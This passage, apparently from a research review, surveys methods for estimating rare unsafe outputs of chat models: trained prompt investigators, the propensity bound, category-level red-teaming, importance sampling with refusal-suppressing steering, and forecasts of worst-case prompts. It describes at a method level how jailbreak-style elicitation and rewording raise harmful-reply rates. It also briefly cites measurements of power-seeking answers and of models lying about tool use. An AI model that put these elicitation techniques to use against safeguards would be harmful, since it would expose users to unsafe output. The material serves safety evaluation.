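The first stage imitates the prompts in a dataset, so it approximates a posterior with that dataset as the prior. Prompts from this stage elicited misconceptions almost as well as prompts from the later training, which added only 3.5 percentage points, but they almost never elicited an exact harmful sentence. An attacker seems to have to move further from typical prompts to elicit rarer outputs.

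These success rates look more alarming than they should, because each test case allowed 25 prompts. For misconceptions and disorders, a case counted as a success if any of the 25 worked. If all the misconceptions were equally hard and the tries independent, a success rate of about 7% per prompt would produce the 85.2%. For harmful sentences and requests, the investigator submitted whichever of the 25 prompts made the target text most probable.

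Li and colleagues also tracked naturalness and success over nine rounds of training on web text. Both fell in the second round, when the penalty for repeating earlier strategies began, and then rose until they levelled off. A trade-off would have moved them in opposite directions. But the penalty probably lowered both by forcing the investigator to use worse prompts, so their moving together is weak evidence on whether natural wording helps.

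In another test, too many rounds of preference training led the investigator to write gibberish, and its success dropped sharply. This unnatural text did badly because the training had broken down. Even some successful prompts in the paper's tables contain misspelled words and repeated fragments, so they are only loosely "natural language".

The choice of dataset for the first stage affected which models the prompts worked on. Li and colleagues normally used WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When they replaced it with UltraChat, whose conversations are synthetic, the investigator still succeeded on all 50 harmful requests against Llama 3.1 8B. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model it had not trained on, its success rate fell from 26% to zero.

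They ran this comparison because WildChat might contain attacks written by people, which could give the investigator an advantage. If that explains the difference, it shows a complication with realistic priors. Some users try to break chatbots, so a model of what people type will treat some attacks as natural.

### The propensity bound

Both methods need some sign of progress before the target has misbehaved. If a prompt draws the unwanted behaviour once in 10,000 replies, a sample of 100 replies will almost certainly contain none, and a prompt that draws it slightly more often will look no different. Transluce, a non-profit research lab where several of Li's co-authors work, developed the propensity bound to deal with this problem.

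According to 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, the bound is a lower limit on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion stated in ordinary language. Transluce used it to train agents to write realistic prompts for Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. Among other results, models sometimes encouraged self-harm in reply to ordinary-seeming prompts.

The method takes responses from a helper model that shows the behaviour more readily than the target does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) gives the reward for a prompt x and a helper's response y as

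λ S(x, y) + log p_target(y | x) − log p_helper(y | x)

where S scores how well the response meets the criterion and λ weights that score. The other two terms correct for the fact that the target might hardly ever write such a response.

Suppose S is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, and the helper writes exactly the responses that the target would write when it misbehaves. If the target misbehaves once in 10,000 replies, the helper gives each of these responses 10,000 times the probability that the target does, so the reward is λ − log 10,000, or λ − 9.2. For a prompt that elicits the behaviour once in 1,000 replies, the reward is λ − 6.9. The agent can learn that the second prompt is better even if 100 direct samples from each would probably contain no misbehaviour.

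A real helper won't match the target's rare responses so well, and any mismatch lowers the average reward, so the result is only a lower bound. A high value is evidence that the target has the behaviour, but a low value may just mean that the helper misbehaves in ways the target wouldn't.

The reward has no term for how natural the prompt is, so an agent trained on it alone could write strange text whenever that raised the bound. Something else in the training, such as the agent's starting model or a separate penalty, must therefore keep the prompts realistic.

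### Natural according to which model?

Lee and colleagues' GFlowNet experiments used GPT-2 as the prior for targets as different as Gemma and Llama. Hardy and colleagues' transfer from GPT-2 to Llama suggests that prompts likely under GPT-2 could be much less likely under the target. Lee and colleagues' success rates therefore can't show whether prompts that are likely under the target draw more unsafe output. All five targets have public weights, so this would be easy to check by scoring the prompts under each target.

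The right prior depends on why the tester wants natural prompts. Lee and colleagues want them partly because simple filters can block high-perplexity text. For that purpose, the relevant likelihood is the one computed by the filter's own model. A tester who wants to estimate expected harm needs the distribution of prompts that users type, and neither GPT-2 nor the target model provides it.

Requiring natural text may also exclude strong attacks. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2025) found in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* that the most effective attacks on safety-tuned chat models tend to be less natural text. Even a fluent prompt may never occur in use exactly as an attacker wrote it, so researchers at Anthropic search over categories of user queries instead.

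## Searching for failures among questions users would ask

In *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026) look for kinds of question that often draw bad replies from a chatbot, such as questions in Chinese about family roles, rather than for single prompts that break it. A user who asks a new question of the same kind will probably get a bad reply too.

"Likely" here means resembling what people send to chatbots, not probable under the target.

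### Generating categories and queries

A category is a short description made of one or more attributes, such as "The query is in Chinese." To learn which categories occur in practice, Rahn and colleagues gathered 1.4 million user messages from public datasets, keeping only the first message of each conversation. About half came from WildChat and a third from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote ten attributes for each message, describing features such as its content, tone and format. Rahn and colleagues split each message's ten attributes into four categories, with one, two, three and four attributes.

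They then fine-tuned the base model Qwen3-8B to make two generators. The category generator writes categories, and the query generator writes a message to fit a given category. Sampling from one and then the other produces query x with frequency

q(x) = Σ p_C(c) × p_Q(x | c)

where p_C(c) is the probability that the category generator writes category c, p_Q(x | c) is the probability that the query generator then writes x, and the sum runs over all categories. This frequency q(x) is meant to approximate how often people would send each message.

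### Scoring a category

To test a category, the query generator writes 16 queries, the target answers each one, and a reward model scores each exchange for how badly the reply breaks a given principle. The category's score is the average of those 16 scores. Rahn and colleagues used twelve principles from the constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in 2023, and trained a separate reward model for each. One principle is that the assistant should not support illegal behaviour, and another is that it should not imply it has a life history.

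The reward models learned from comparisons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote replies ranging from good to bad, and GPT-4.1-Mini picked the worse of two exchanges. Training fits the scores r₁ and r₂ so that the probability of the first exchange being judged worse is

1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

A gap of 1 therefore means a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only the gaps between scores are meaningful, so a score of zero does not separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones.

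A search that only maximizes this score can succeed by asking the target to misbehave. To prevent that, Rahn and colleagues trained a filter model to score how innocent a query looks. If a query scores below a chosen threshold, the exchange gets the minimum reward, however bad the reply is. Raising the threshold restricts the search to queries that look more innocent.

### Two search algorithms

Category-level reinforcement learning (CRL) trains the category generator to write higher-scoring categories. It compares categories in pairs. If one scores 4 and the other 1, the update makes the first more probable and the second less so, in proportion to the gap of 3. Rahn and colleagues scored each category by its worst exchange during training, because this produced categories with higher average scores than training on the average did.

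The query generator stays fixed. The search can change the kinds of question it tests but can't refine the wording of a single question, which helps keep the queries realistic.

Query-category iteration (QCI) needs no further training of the generators. It keeps a pool of the five worst exchanges found so far. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reads them and lists five attributes that the queries seem to share. The program then tries 240 new queries: 40 from categories with one of those attributes, 40 from categories with two, and so on up to five, plus 40 from random categories. Trying subsets helps to separate the attributes that cause the bad replies from those that happen to accompany them. The five worst exchanges, old or new, form the next pool. Because each search settles quickly on one region, Rahn and colleagues ran 15 in parallel and kept the best category from any of them.

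### The gain over random sampling

The comparison method, random sampling, drew categories from the untrained category generator and kept the one with the highest score. Each method could send 102,400 queries to the target, enough for random sampling to test 6,400 categories. This budget does not count training or the calls to Claude.

Rahn and colleagues tested seven chat models. They tried all twelve principles on Llama 3.1 8B, but only four each on Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 30B and GPT-4.1-Mini. The other three, all Claude models, appear only in the examples. The table gives the best category's score for two of the models, averaged over three runs.

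| Target | Principle | Random sampling | CRL | QCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AI supremacy | 2.87 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abuse | 0.38 | 9.80 | 6.55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Illegal activity | −2.25 | 3.21 | 1.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Religious discrimination | −0.90 | 4.84 | 5.32 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | AI supremacy | 1.46 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Abuse | −1.06 | 7.75 | 3.26 |
| GPT-4.1-Mini | Illegal activity | −1.63 | 2.40 | 2.13 |
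| GPT-4.1-Mini | Religious discrimination | −1.71 | 2.57 | 2.82 |

Both algorithms beat random sampling in all 24 pairings of model and principle. Across the twelve principles on Llama, the average gain was 7.6 points for CRL and 6.3 for QCI. Even the smallest gain, 2.2 points, corresponds to a 90% chance that the judge would rate the algorithm's exchange as worse than the one found by random sampling. QCI improved faster at first, but CRL usually finished ahead. Random sampling never caught up, so the experiment can't show how many queries it would have needed to match either algorithm.

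Rahn and colleagues switched the filter off for this comparison, so these gains are weaker evidence about ordinary users than they seem. In one run against GPT-4.1-Mini, the category that CRL found for the abuse principle included instructions to be rude and aggressive, and the model swore at the user in Spanish. QCI's best category also included requests for insults. The scores therefore show that the algorithms are good at finding violations of any kind, including those a user requests. Rahn and colleagues report no comparable scores with the filter on.

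The random baseline is also a weak version of natural sampling. It reports only the category with the worst average, and one terrible reply among 16 barely changes a category's average. A real deployment would expose every bad reply, although Rahn and colleagues liken the baseline to "simulating a deployment" in a blog post about the work. Random categories are broad, since the generator was trained on categories with at most four attributes, while some of CRL's had more than ten. Part of the gain may come from searching in narrower categories.

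### Harmless-looking categories

With the filter on, the searches found questions that an ordinary user might well ask. In one category, a user asks in Russian for a certain number of disadvantages of Paris, based on tourists' complaints. Claude 3.5 Haiku often listed "aggressive migrants" among them. A judge found that 29% of its replies presented migrants as a problem.

Rahn and colleagues then changed one attribute at a time, replacing Russian with five other languages, Paris with five other cities, and each of the remaining two attributes with five alternatives. All 20 changes lowered the unsafe rate. A question about Rome, or one in Polish, is presumably about as natural as the original, so the rate can vary a good deal between similar kinds of ordinary question, and how ordinary a question sounds is a poor guide to the reply it will draw.

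Some of the other violations are debatable. When Chinese-speaking users asked for a casual essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 often wrote in the first person about childhood memories and its parents' preparations. This breaks the rule against implying a life history, but a first-person narrator is a reasonable choice for a casual essay, and few users would think the memories were the model's own. Rahn and colleagues also picked their examples for being surprising, so the examples can't show how common such categories are.

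Random sampling can easily miss failures in a narrow category, even when they would affect many users. Suppose the Paris category makes up one in 100,000 queries, a figure invented for illustration. A random sample of 102,400 queries would contain about one query from the category, and the chance of seeing at least one reply that criticized migrants would be about one in four. Sixteen queries from the category would almost certainly reveal the problem. In a deployment with a billion queries, about 2,900 users would receive a reply that criticized migrants.

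*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in real ChatGPT traffic, OpenAI's graders flagged 63.4 of every 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4 Thinking for harassment and 4.6 for extremism. At those rates, a random sample of 102,400 replies would contain about 65 cases of harassment, enough to study, but only about five of extremism.

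Natural traffic can also contain failures that deliberately difficult prompts miss. OpenAI keeps a set of difficult user prompts that it selected because they made earlier models misbehave. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4's unsafe rate on this set was 0.0%, but the graders flagged 11.4 replies per 100,000 in ChatGPT.

### Does a query's probability predict its unsafe rate?

Rahn and colleagues don't report whether more probable queries or categories get worse replies. Their algorithms search for categories with a high average violation score and don't account for how common each category is, although expected harm depends on both.

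The attribute-removal test by Rahn and colleagues doesn't show how harm and frequency are related across categories in general. Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested crimes when asked for ten "grey market" business ideas in the car trade, in a minimalist style with brief descriptions. As the researchers removed attributes at random, the category became broader, and therefore more common, and its average score fell. But the search had chosen this combination of attributes because it scored highly, so almost any change was likely to lower the score, even if harm and frequency were unrelated in general.

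The random baseline offers a better way to find out. Each run tested up to 6,400 categories that nobody had selected for harm, and the category generator can compute a probability for each. Plotting score against probability would require no new queries to the target. The probability of any one description would understate the category's probability, though, because the generator could describe the same category in many sentences and would divide the probability among them. Counting how many messages in the original logs fit each category would avoid this problem.

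Such a plot would show likelihood under user traffic. To measure likelihood under the target model, a researcher would have to score the queries with that model, which is possible for the three open models in the comparison.

### Do public chat logs resemble a deployment's users?

The queries are only as realistic as the logs they are based on. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) built the *WildChat* dataset by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 in return for permission to publish the conversations. Users needed no account. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this arrangement may have attracted people who were unusually technical, lived where ChatGPT was banned, or wanted to push the model's limits.

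OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat, against 3.08% in a sample from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 0.16% in ShareGPT, a set of conversations that users chose to share. Some WildChat users pasted in attacks that were circulating online, and the most common of these appeared 3,903 times. A bank's customer-service assistant would presumably see much less of this. LMSYS-Chat-1M is also unusual because its "gamified" interface invited people to compare models head to head, according to *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025).

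Chinese and Russian each account for more than a tenth of WildChat's messages, which may be why so many of the categories that Rahn and colleagues print are in those languages. A company with few Russian-speaking customers has less reason to worry about the Paris category.

Even English prompts differ a great deal from place to place. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026) compared groups of English prompts within WildChat using MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches zero as two collections of text diverge. The score averaged 0.54 between prompts from different periods but only 0.05 between prompts from different places, such as California and Tokyo. A generator that fits WildChat as a whole might therefore fit one region's users badly.

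Newer logs aren't a simple fix. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) reports huge spikes in that release's daily traffic and uses only the conversations from before September 2024.

Despite these problems, WildChat predicts failure rates in ChatGPT fairly well. Williams and colleagues took 100,000 WildChat conversations, had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each, and compared the unsafe rates with those in real traffic. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates based on recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat also correctly predicted which of two models would do better in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%.

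The match is much worse for failures that involve tools. A companion post, *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), reports errors about 37 times as large for six categories related to agentic work, such as lying about tool use. WildChat's chatbot had no tools, files or web access, so its users had little reason to ask for such work.

These tests support Rahn and colleagues' method only indirectly. OpenAI's researchers replayed real conversations, whereas the query generator writes new opening messages. Even when the overall rate is accurate, a narrow category may be more or less common in the logs than in a deployment. Rahn and colleagues also removed exact duplicates from their data, so a message that a thousand people sent counts only once. That is sensible for finding varied failures, but it makes the generator's frequencies a poor estimate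 of how often users send the most common messages.

A developer with private logs could check how well the generator matches its own users' questions. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 2 on different datasets and measured how well each copy predicted the opening prompts in the others. The developer could similarly compute the log perplexity of its users' messages under a model trained on public logs and compare it with that of public messages held out of training. If the users' messages were much less predictable, the generator would probably be missing many of the questions they ask.

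## Rare harmful outputs after ordinary prompts

If 5% of the replies to a prompt are unsafe, a tester who reads ten of them has a 60% chance of seeing only safe ones. The rate is probably far below 5% for most prompts that people send to chatbots, so comparing likely prompts with unlikely ones requires a way to measure very small rates.

### One reply per prompt

Many safety tests generate a single reply to each prompt, often greedily, by always taking the most probable next token. Greedy tests tend to miss unsafe replies that are rare. If a chatbot refuses a request 98% of the time, its greedy reply will probably be a refusal, and the test will record an unsafe rate of zero.

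Sampling one random reply per prompt gives the right average unsafe rate but doesn't show how the risk is spread across prompts. Suppose a test of 300 prompts finds six unsafe replies. Every prompt might have a 2% unsafe rate, or six prompts might fail every time and the rest might never fail. The average is 2% either way, but in the second case a developer could fix the problem by finding those six prompts.

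*The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that judging each prompt by a single reply misclassifies 7.6% of them. It found that replies were most consistent at a temperature of zero, but consistent replies can still be unrepresentative. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful replies at every temperature tested and warns that sampling three or fewer replies per prompt can miss them.

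More replies also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags one safe reply in 1,000, a prompt with 100 safe replies has about a 10% chance of at least one false alarm. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment with 100 replies to each of 50 harmful requests, where different evaluation procedures produced sharply different success rates. Some replies were incoherent but happened to contain words related to the request.

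### Ten thousand replies to the same request

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) ran the largest of these experiments in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. They sent 313 requests to five open chat models, all trained to refuse harmful ones, and sampled 10,000 replies to each request. Every request asked for something harmful, such as help with a scam, so these were not ordinary prompts. But they were plainly worded and used no tricks to get round the models' training.

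| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy reply | Requests with at least one harmful reply in 10,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% | 6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% | 40 |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% | 27 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% | 60 |

Olmo's 60-fold increase starts from a single request, since 0.3% of 313 is one. The later figure of 17.9% is 56 requests.

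The percentages are shares of requests that drew at least one harmful reply, so a request counts the same whether one or 9,000 of its 10,000 replies are harmful. This can make the safer of two models look worse. Suppose model A gives harmful replies 10% of the time on a tenth of requests, model B does so 0.1% of the time on half of requests, and neither fails on the rest. After 10,000 replies per request, B has failed on five times as many requests as A, but A has produced 20 times as many harmful replies. Angell and colleagues saw a ranking change in this way. Llama 3.1 8B looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few replies per request but less safe after 1,000.

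The judge's errors could account for part of the increase. Even if Olmo never wrote anything harmful, a judge that wrongly flagged one reply in 50,000 would produce a figure of about 18%. To produce Llama 3.1 8B's 74% through errors alone, the judge would have to wrongly flag about one reply in 7,400. The same judge scored both models, so its errors probably can't explain most of Llama's figure unless Llama's refusals are much easier to mistake for harmful answers than Olmo's.

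### Importance sampling

Even 10,000 replies are too few to measure very small rates. OpenAI calculates that a behaviour must occur in about three of every 100,000 replies to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of 100,000. At lower rates, a direct sample will often contain no failures, and an estimate of zero can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰, as Wu and Hilton (2025) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*.

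Importance sampling gets round this by drawing replies from a second model that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues make the second model from the target itself. They use activation steering, which alters a model's internal activations as it writes, in this case so that it refuses less. The less safe model writes k replies to a request, and the judge marks each as harmful or not. Both models then score every harmful reply, and the program computes

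h(x) ≈ (1/k) × Σ J(yᵢ) × p_target(yᵢ | x) / p_unsafe(yᵢ | x)

where yᵢ is a reply from the less safe model, and J is 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for a safe one. The ratio of probabilities is the reply's weight. If the less safe model writes a reply 500 times as often as the target would, the reply counts for only 1/500.

Suppose that only three replies to a request are possible:

| Reply | Probability under the target | Probability under the less safe model | Weight |
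|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 99.9% | 50% | not needed |
| Harmful answer A | 0.08% | 40% | 0.002 |
| Harmful answer B | 0.02% | 10% | 0.002 |

In 1,000 replies from the less safe model, about 500 will be harmful. Their weights add up to 1, and dividing that sum by 1,000 gives 0.1%, the target's true unsafe rate, with a standard error of about 3% of that rate. A direct sample of 1,000 replies from the target would contain one harmful reply on average, and 37% of such samples would contain none.

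The example works well because the less safe model writes the two harmful answers in the same proportions as the target. Suppose instead that it writes answer B 49.99% of the time and answer A only 0.01% of the time. The weights are then 8 for A and 0.0004 for B. About nine times in ten, a sample of 1,000 replies won't contain A at all, and the estimate will be around 0.02%, a fifth of the true rate. If A appears once, the estimate jumps to 0.82%. The average over many repetitions is still correct, but a tester who runs the method once will usually get an estimate that is much too low.

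Long replies make this problem worse, because the weight is a product over all the tokens. If the less safe model gives every token 5% more probability than the target does, a 200-token reply is about 17,000 times as likely under the less safe model. To control the weights, Angell and colleagues mix the two models' token probabilities. They can also let the target take over after the opening of the reply. The remaining tokens are then sampled with the target's own probabilities, so they don't affect the weight. They choose the amount of steering, the amount of mixing and the switch point on 10% of the requests, then use those settings for all the requests.

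The same correction works for prompts. A trained attacker sends prompts in different proportions than users do, but multiplying each result by the ratio of the prompt's frequency in use to its frequency in the attacker's sample would recover expected harm. Wu and Hilton tested this on a small scale, using transformers of one to four layers and prompts drawn from artificial distributions. They estimated how often a particular token became the model's top prediction, which happened for between one prompt in 100,000 and one in a billion. Importance sampling over prompts outperformed both direct sampling and methods that extrapolated from the models' internal activations. But Wu and Hilton could compute each prompt's exact probability because they had drawn its tokens independently, and a tester doesn't have that probability for the prompts a user might type.

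### Accuracy and savings

Angell and colleagues sampled 1,000 replies per request from the less safe model and got estimates that generally agreed with those from 10,000 direct replies. They report that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and that 500 are enough to estimate rates of around one in 10,000. Choosing the steering settings takes some extra sampling.

The comparison covers only requests with at least one harmful reply among the 10,000 sampled, which leaves out 82% of requests for Olmo. The paper estimates rates as low as five in a trillion for individual requests, too low to check with a direct sample of practical size. Direct estimates are also imprecise near the bottom of their range. Ten harmful replies in 10,000 give a rate of 0.1%, with a 95% interval from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

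A test by another group gave less favourable results. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) ran the method on Llama 3.1 8B with about 1,000 replies and compared it with their own method. The table gives averages over five runs.

| Category of request | 10,000 direct replies | Importance sampling | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
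| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

Importance sampling's estimates were off by 31%, 44% and 129%, but Liu and colleagues may not have set it up well. The method has an advantage only if its sampling model is less safe than the target. Theirs wrote harmful replies to the disinformation requests 2.3% of the time, slightly less often than the target did, and to the hate and harassment requests only half as often as the target.

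Liu and colleagues' alternative, the weighted ensemble, samples only from the target. At several points during generation, the program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to turn harmful. It copies replies in the sparse groups, drops some in the crowded ones, and adjusts their weights so that each group keeps the same total weight. More of the computing goes to replies that might turn harmful. The results in the table are closer to the direct rates, but in two of the categories harmful replies were hardly rare enough to need a special method. For disinformation, 1,024 direct replies would contain about 27 harmful ones, and estimates from such samples would vary from run to run about as much as the weighted ensemble's did.

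Toxic text from a tiny story-writing model was much rarer, with a true rate of about 1.2 in 100,000. Over 40 runs, one version of the weighted ensemble produced an average estimate within 1% of that rate, but the estimates varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. Liu and colleagues report that this version had a twofold gain over direct sampling. The same measure for importance sampling, calculated from the spread of its estimates, is about 0.6, which is worse than direct sampling. The reported 10- to 20-fold savings therefore evidently depend on having a less safe model that works well for the task.

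The weighted ensemble is more accurate than importance sampling if the developer later broadens the definition of harm. When Liu and colleagues reused stored replies under a much broader definition, importance sampling underestimated the new rate by 58%, because its sampling model had concentrated on the original kind of harm. Most versions of the weighted ensemble gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate.

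Another option is to extrapolate from the less safe model instead of reweighting its replies. Pernice and Aranguri blend the target with a version that has lost most of its tendency to refuse, and measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request. As the target's share of the blend grows, the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line. If the rate is 10% when the target makes up half the blend and 1% when it makes up 70%, extending the line to the target alone gives a rate of about 0.03%.

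On Qwen3 4B, this method needed up to 30 times fewer replies than direct sampling and beat importance sampling. However, the test was whether it could separate requests the model never complied with in 100,000 replies from those it complied with at least once. A method could pass this test by ranking requests correctly, even if every compliance rate it estimated was off by a factor of ten.

### Rewording a request

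Because their estimates took less computation, Angell and colleagues could test many wordings of the same request. They had the chatbot Grok 3 rewrite 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to make them more effective at drawing unsafe output. The rewrites often changed the rate of unsafe output by several orders of magnitude.

They checked this by directly sampling 100 replies to each of 100 of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful reply to 11% of these requests in their original wording and 61% in the wording with the highest estimated risk. The figures rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. The check matters because the highest of 25 noisy estimates is usually too high. It still compares each original with the rewrite that had the highest estimated risk, so it doesn't show the effect of a typical rewrite.

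Some rewrites also changed the meaning. In one printed example, a customer wants to "trick" a shop into giving a refund. The rewrite leaves out the trick and asks how to proceed legally, which a chatbot has much less reason to refuse.

The 7,725 rewrites could help show whether likelier wording is more dangerous, once people had removed those that changed the meaning. Researchers would only need to score each remaining rewrite's log perplexity under the target model, without generating new replies. Angell and colleagues report no such comparison.

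In the direct check, the original wording of 83% to 95% of the requests drew no harmful reply in 100 attempts. A sample of 100 replies per wording is therefore too small to compare two wordings on a well-defended chat model. Often neither would draw a harmful reply, even if one was 50 times as likely to do so as the other.

Angell and colleagues came closest to ordinary prompts with two sets of 20 questions that didn't ask for harm. One set invited the model to flatter the user by agreeing with their opinion, and the other invited it to make things up, for example about an octopus that doesn't exist. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was largest for flattery, which was rarer than invention. But Angell and colleagues chose leading questions, because a typical harmless prompt would have produced either fault too rarely for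 them to check the estimates.

### Forecasting the worst prompt from a small sample

Even accurate measurements of each tested prompt's unsafe rate don't cover the prompts that nobody tested. Jones and colleagues use the highest elicitation probabilities in a small sample of prompts to forecast the highest in a much larger set.

Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n reaches or exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with floods and other record events, suggests that for large n

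−log Q(n) ≈ C × n^(−k)

where C and k are constants. Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts then multiplies −log Q by the same fraction. Jones and colleagues fit the equivalent straight line to the ten highest scores in the sample and extend it.

For example, suppose one prompt in 100 has an unsafe rate of at least 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a rate of at least 0.1%. The negative logs are 9.21 and 6.91, so the fraction is 0.75. Extending the pattern gives:

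| One prompt in | −log Q | Unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.56% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2.1% (forecast) |

Simply multiplying the rate by ten each time would have given 10% in the last row, and an impossible 1,000% two rows further down.

Jones and colleagues tested whether a sample of prompts could forecast the worst result in a larger set. Their prompts were designed to get information about 19 dangerous substances from Claude models, and they mostly scored each prompt by the probability that the model would produce one particular harmful sentence. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest score among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and deployments of up to 90,000, 72% of the forecasts were that close, and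 the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores was off by a factor of about 250.

If the 72% and the average cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so most forecasts were decent but some were far off. Forecasts that are too low give false reassurance, and this happened in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

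The forecasts were much more accurate in a smaller experiment that scored prompts by sampling replies. Jones and colleagues drew 100 to 500 replies per prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those containing a telling keyword. The average error was a factor of about 1.5. In a test closer to ordinary use, they took 100,000 generated instructions that set a model up as an assistant in fields such as sales or medicine, and measured how likely the model was under each one to choose a power-seeking or similarly misaligned answer to multiple-choice questions. Where no instruction in the sample had raised that probability above one half, the average error was again a factor of about 1.5. The prompts and questions were synthetic, and a model's choice between two options may not match what it does in a conversation.

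### When the sample lacks a kind of prompt

These forecasts assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution. This held in the misuse experiments because one model wrote all the prompts for a substance from the same instruction, and Jones and colleagues then split them into test and deployment sets. But real users change their habits, and attackers adapt when an attempt fails.

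Angell and colleagues also gave their version of the forecast an easy test. They put 30% of the rewritten requests in the evaluation set and the rest in the deployment set. With 25 rewrites of each request, nearly every request must have had rewrites in both sets, so only the wording of the deployment prompts was new. They estimated the chance that at least one of n deployment prompts would exceed a given level of risk as 1 − (1 − s)ⁿ, where s is the share of evaluation prompts that exceed it. Because they didn't extrapolate beyond the risks seen in evaluation, this estimate is zero when no evaluation prompt exceeds the level, however large n is.

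A test set drawn from the deployment distribution can still mislead if it happens to contain none of the most dangerous kind of prompt. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) constructs an example with a chatbot guarding a password, where specially optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. A test set of 44 prompts had an 87% chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts had a 94% chance of containing at least one. A line fitted to the milder prompts can't predict how well the optimized ones will work.

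Something similar seems to happen with real prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum took WildChat prompts marked as toxic and scored each by the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. Jones and colleagues' method underestimated the worst case for all eleven models tested, ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the method used 250 prompts to forecast the probability for the worst of 2,050 prompts, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60.

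Schwarzer and Niekum address this by training the model until the forecast fits it. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and a gentler version reduced it by a factor of about 3 on the WildChat prompts. But the training requires risk scores for a deployment-sized set of prompts, so it doesn't help a developer who has no examples of the dangerous prompts.

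A sample of very likely prompts is therefore a poor basis for forecasting how dangerous unlikely ones are. The likely prompts may follow a clear trend, while an unlikely kind of prompt that is missing from the sample is far more dangerous than the trend predicts.

### Likelihood of the reply

BLOOM-WILT, an auditing method from 2026, measures the likelihood of the target's output rather than that of the prompt. One model plays the user in a series of invented scenarios, the target replies, and a judge rates how strongly each conversation shows some unwanted behaviour. The method can revise the simulated user's messages based on earlier attempts, or shift the probabilities used to sample the target's tokens.

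The main comparison tested Qwen3.5 4B for encouraging self-harm. The best of several ordinary attempts received an average rating of 51%. Revising the user's messages raised this to 66%, and shifting the output sampling raised it to 99.5%. The more harmful replies from shifted sampling were no less likely, token by token, than the ordinary ones. Their average token probability under the unmodified target was 54%, compared with 51% for the ordinary replies.

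The unmodified model may still write these replies only rarely, because an average over tokens can hide the few places where a reply turns from refusing to complying. If one token has a probability of 1% and the other 99 have 50%, the average is still 49.5%, but the model would take that turn only once in 100 attempts. The 99.5% figure also comes from ratings of how strong the behaviour was, so it isn't the rate of unsafe replies. To get that rate, a tester would have to reweight the shifted replies, as in importance sampling.

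### Combining frequency with the unsafe rate

The expected harm from a prompt is how often it occurs times its unsafe rate, so an error in either causes a proportional error in the estimate. Suppose a kind of question makes up 1% of traffic and a tester finds no unsafe replies in 1,000. The true rate could be as high as 0.3%, so in a billion prompts, such questions could produce anywhere from zero to 30,000 unsafe replies. If the tester found none in 100,000 replies, the upper limit would fall to about 300.

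Angell and colleagues, by contrast, estimate how often the five models give unsafe responses to 313 harmful requests, but not how often people send those requests. Their results therefore can't show how much harm the models would do in use.

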